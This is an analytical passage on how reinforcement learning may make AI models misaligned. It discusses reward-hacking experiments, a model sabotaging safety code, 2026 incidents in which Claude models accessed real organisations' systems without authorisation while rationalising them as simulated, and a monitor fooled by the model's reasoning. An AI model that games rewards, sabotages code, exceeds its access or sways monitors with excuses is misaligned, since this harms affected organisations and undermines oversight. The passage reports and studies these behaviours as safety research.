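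Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks favors whatever behavior succeeds. Suppose 90% of a model's attempts at coding tasks are honest and 10% cheat, and that honest attempts pass the tests 20% of the time while cheating attempts pass 40% of the time. If each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, the share that cheat grows quickly.

| Rounds of training | Cheating share if it passes 40% of the time | If it passes 20% | If it passes 10% |
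|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 47% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 78% | 10% | 0.3% |

The outcome depends on how well the tests detect cheating. Byrnes accepts that developers can improve the tests, and describes the problem as an exchange rate in which developers gain competence but lose some trustworthiness. He doubts that the loss can fall to zero, because instrumental convergence means that a strong enough search for success will tend to favour seeking power. He also expects that a language model capable of superintelligence would need far more of this training, so human text would have much less influence on its behaviour.

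### Studies of models that seek reward

Experiments support the first part of this argument. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real tasks that allowed such cheating. As the model learned to get high scores in ways the developers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests. When asked to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

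The researchers then changed the instructions to say that cheating was acceptable during training. The model cheated just as much, but its misalignment in other situations fell by 75–90%. Byrnes's account of selection doesn't explain this drop, because the same behaviour succeeded in both cases. The character view does explain it, because a model learns something about what kind of assistant it is when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. Similarly, the models that wrote insecure code for a class stayed well behaved.

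Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a similar effect in a more capable model. The company had trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack, where the model could not complete its task honestly, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's production models never did.

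These models also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so reinforcement does not always weaken good behaviour this much. The assessment also measured biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement training and 1.7 near the end. This may be partly because Anthropic includes tasks designed to teach restraint. Some of these are impossible, and the model gets a reward only if it accepts failure.

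Anthropic tested the effect of those restraint tasks on Claude Mythos 5, the model that behaved worst in its assessment. Midway through training, the model's average score was 5.2. It fell to 2.8 in a version then trained with more of the tasks, but only to 4.1 in the version Anthropic released. The company had left out early versions of the tasks, partly because staff found the model more useful without them, and now considers that a mistake. Reinforcement can therefore strengthen good behaviour as well as weaken it, but commercial pressure may affect which happens.

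Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is less encouraged by such fixes. He thinks present methods produce models that want high scores and will increasingly lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, he says, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If so, a falling rate of detected cheating could mean that a model has become either more honest or harder to catch. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement training to improve safety.

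Wanting a high score is not a very human motive, although students who care only about grades have a similar one. It is also simpler than the complicated mix of drives that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. A model could have this motive and still draw on human ideas about cheating, authority and excuses when deciding how to act on it.

### What the 2026 incidents revealed

The assessment mainly covered four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. The models were doing security exercises and were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

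In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to this error, because the models' written reasoning often referred to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after finding that Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that its surroundings were real. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the surroundings were real when researchers showed them the same evidence without the preceding work. Making the evidence somewhat clearer did not change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

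Anthropic identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. People show both faults too. An engineer under pressure to finish, for example, may find reasons to believe that a warning light is faulty. But the models also had a reason for this mistake that people don't have. Much of their training takes place in simulated environments, so they may have learned to assume that they are in one whenever they are unsure. One model concluded that it was exploring a complete replica of the internet, an idea unlikely to occur to a person.

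The resemblance to human self-deception may also be only in the wording. Mythos 5's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outsider would see the answer. A person protecting their reputation might do the same, but so might a system that had learned which answers get good ratings.

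The assessment found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other copies or tried to hide what they had done. That counts against the idea that present models are secretly plotting to take over. Carlsmith argued in 2025 that if alien motives were common, capable models should already be reasoning that they want a different world from the one people want, and that they should therefore scheme to get it. The incidents involved no such reasoning, but they show that a model can do serious harm without it, by caring too much about finishing a task.

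A model's explanations can also be persuasive. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which contained repeated claims that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half of them. If an AI monitor has learned from the same human text as the model it checks, it may accept excuses that sound sensible to people.

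### Limited ability as the main reassurance

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it didn't know about. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training and tests of its current models. It also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

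METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

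The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, so it is not an independent test of the models. It also does not show that their motives are alien, but it does mean that good behaviour so far gives little assurance about what more capable models would do. Cotra similarly argues that researchers across the industry have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has taught them to do well on alignment tests.

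The models' limited ability also provides some safety, but only temporarily. If the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic continues, researchers will have less time to find out what motives the models have before the models become capable enough for those motives to matter much more.
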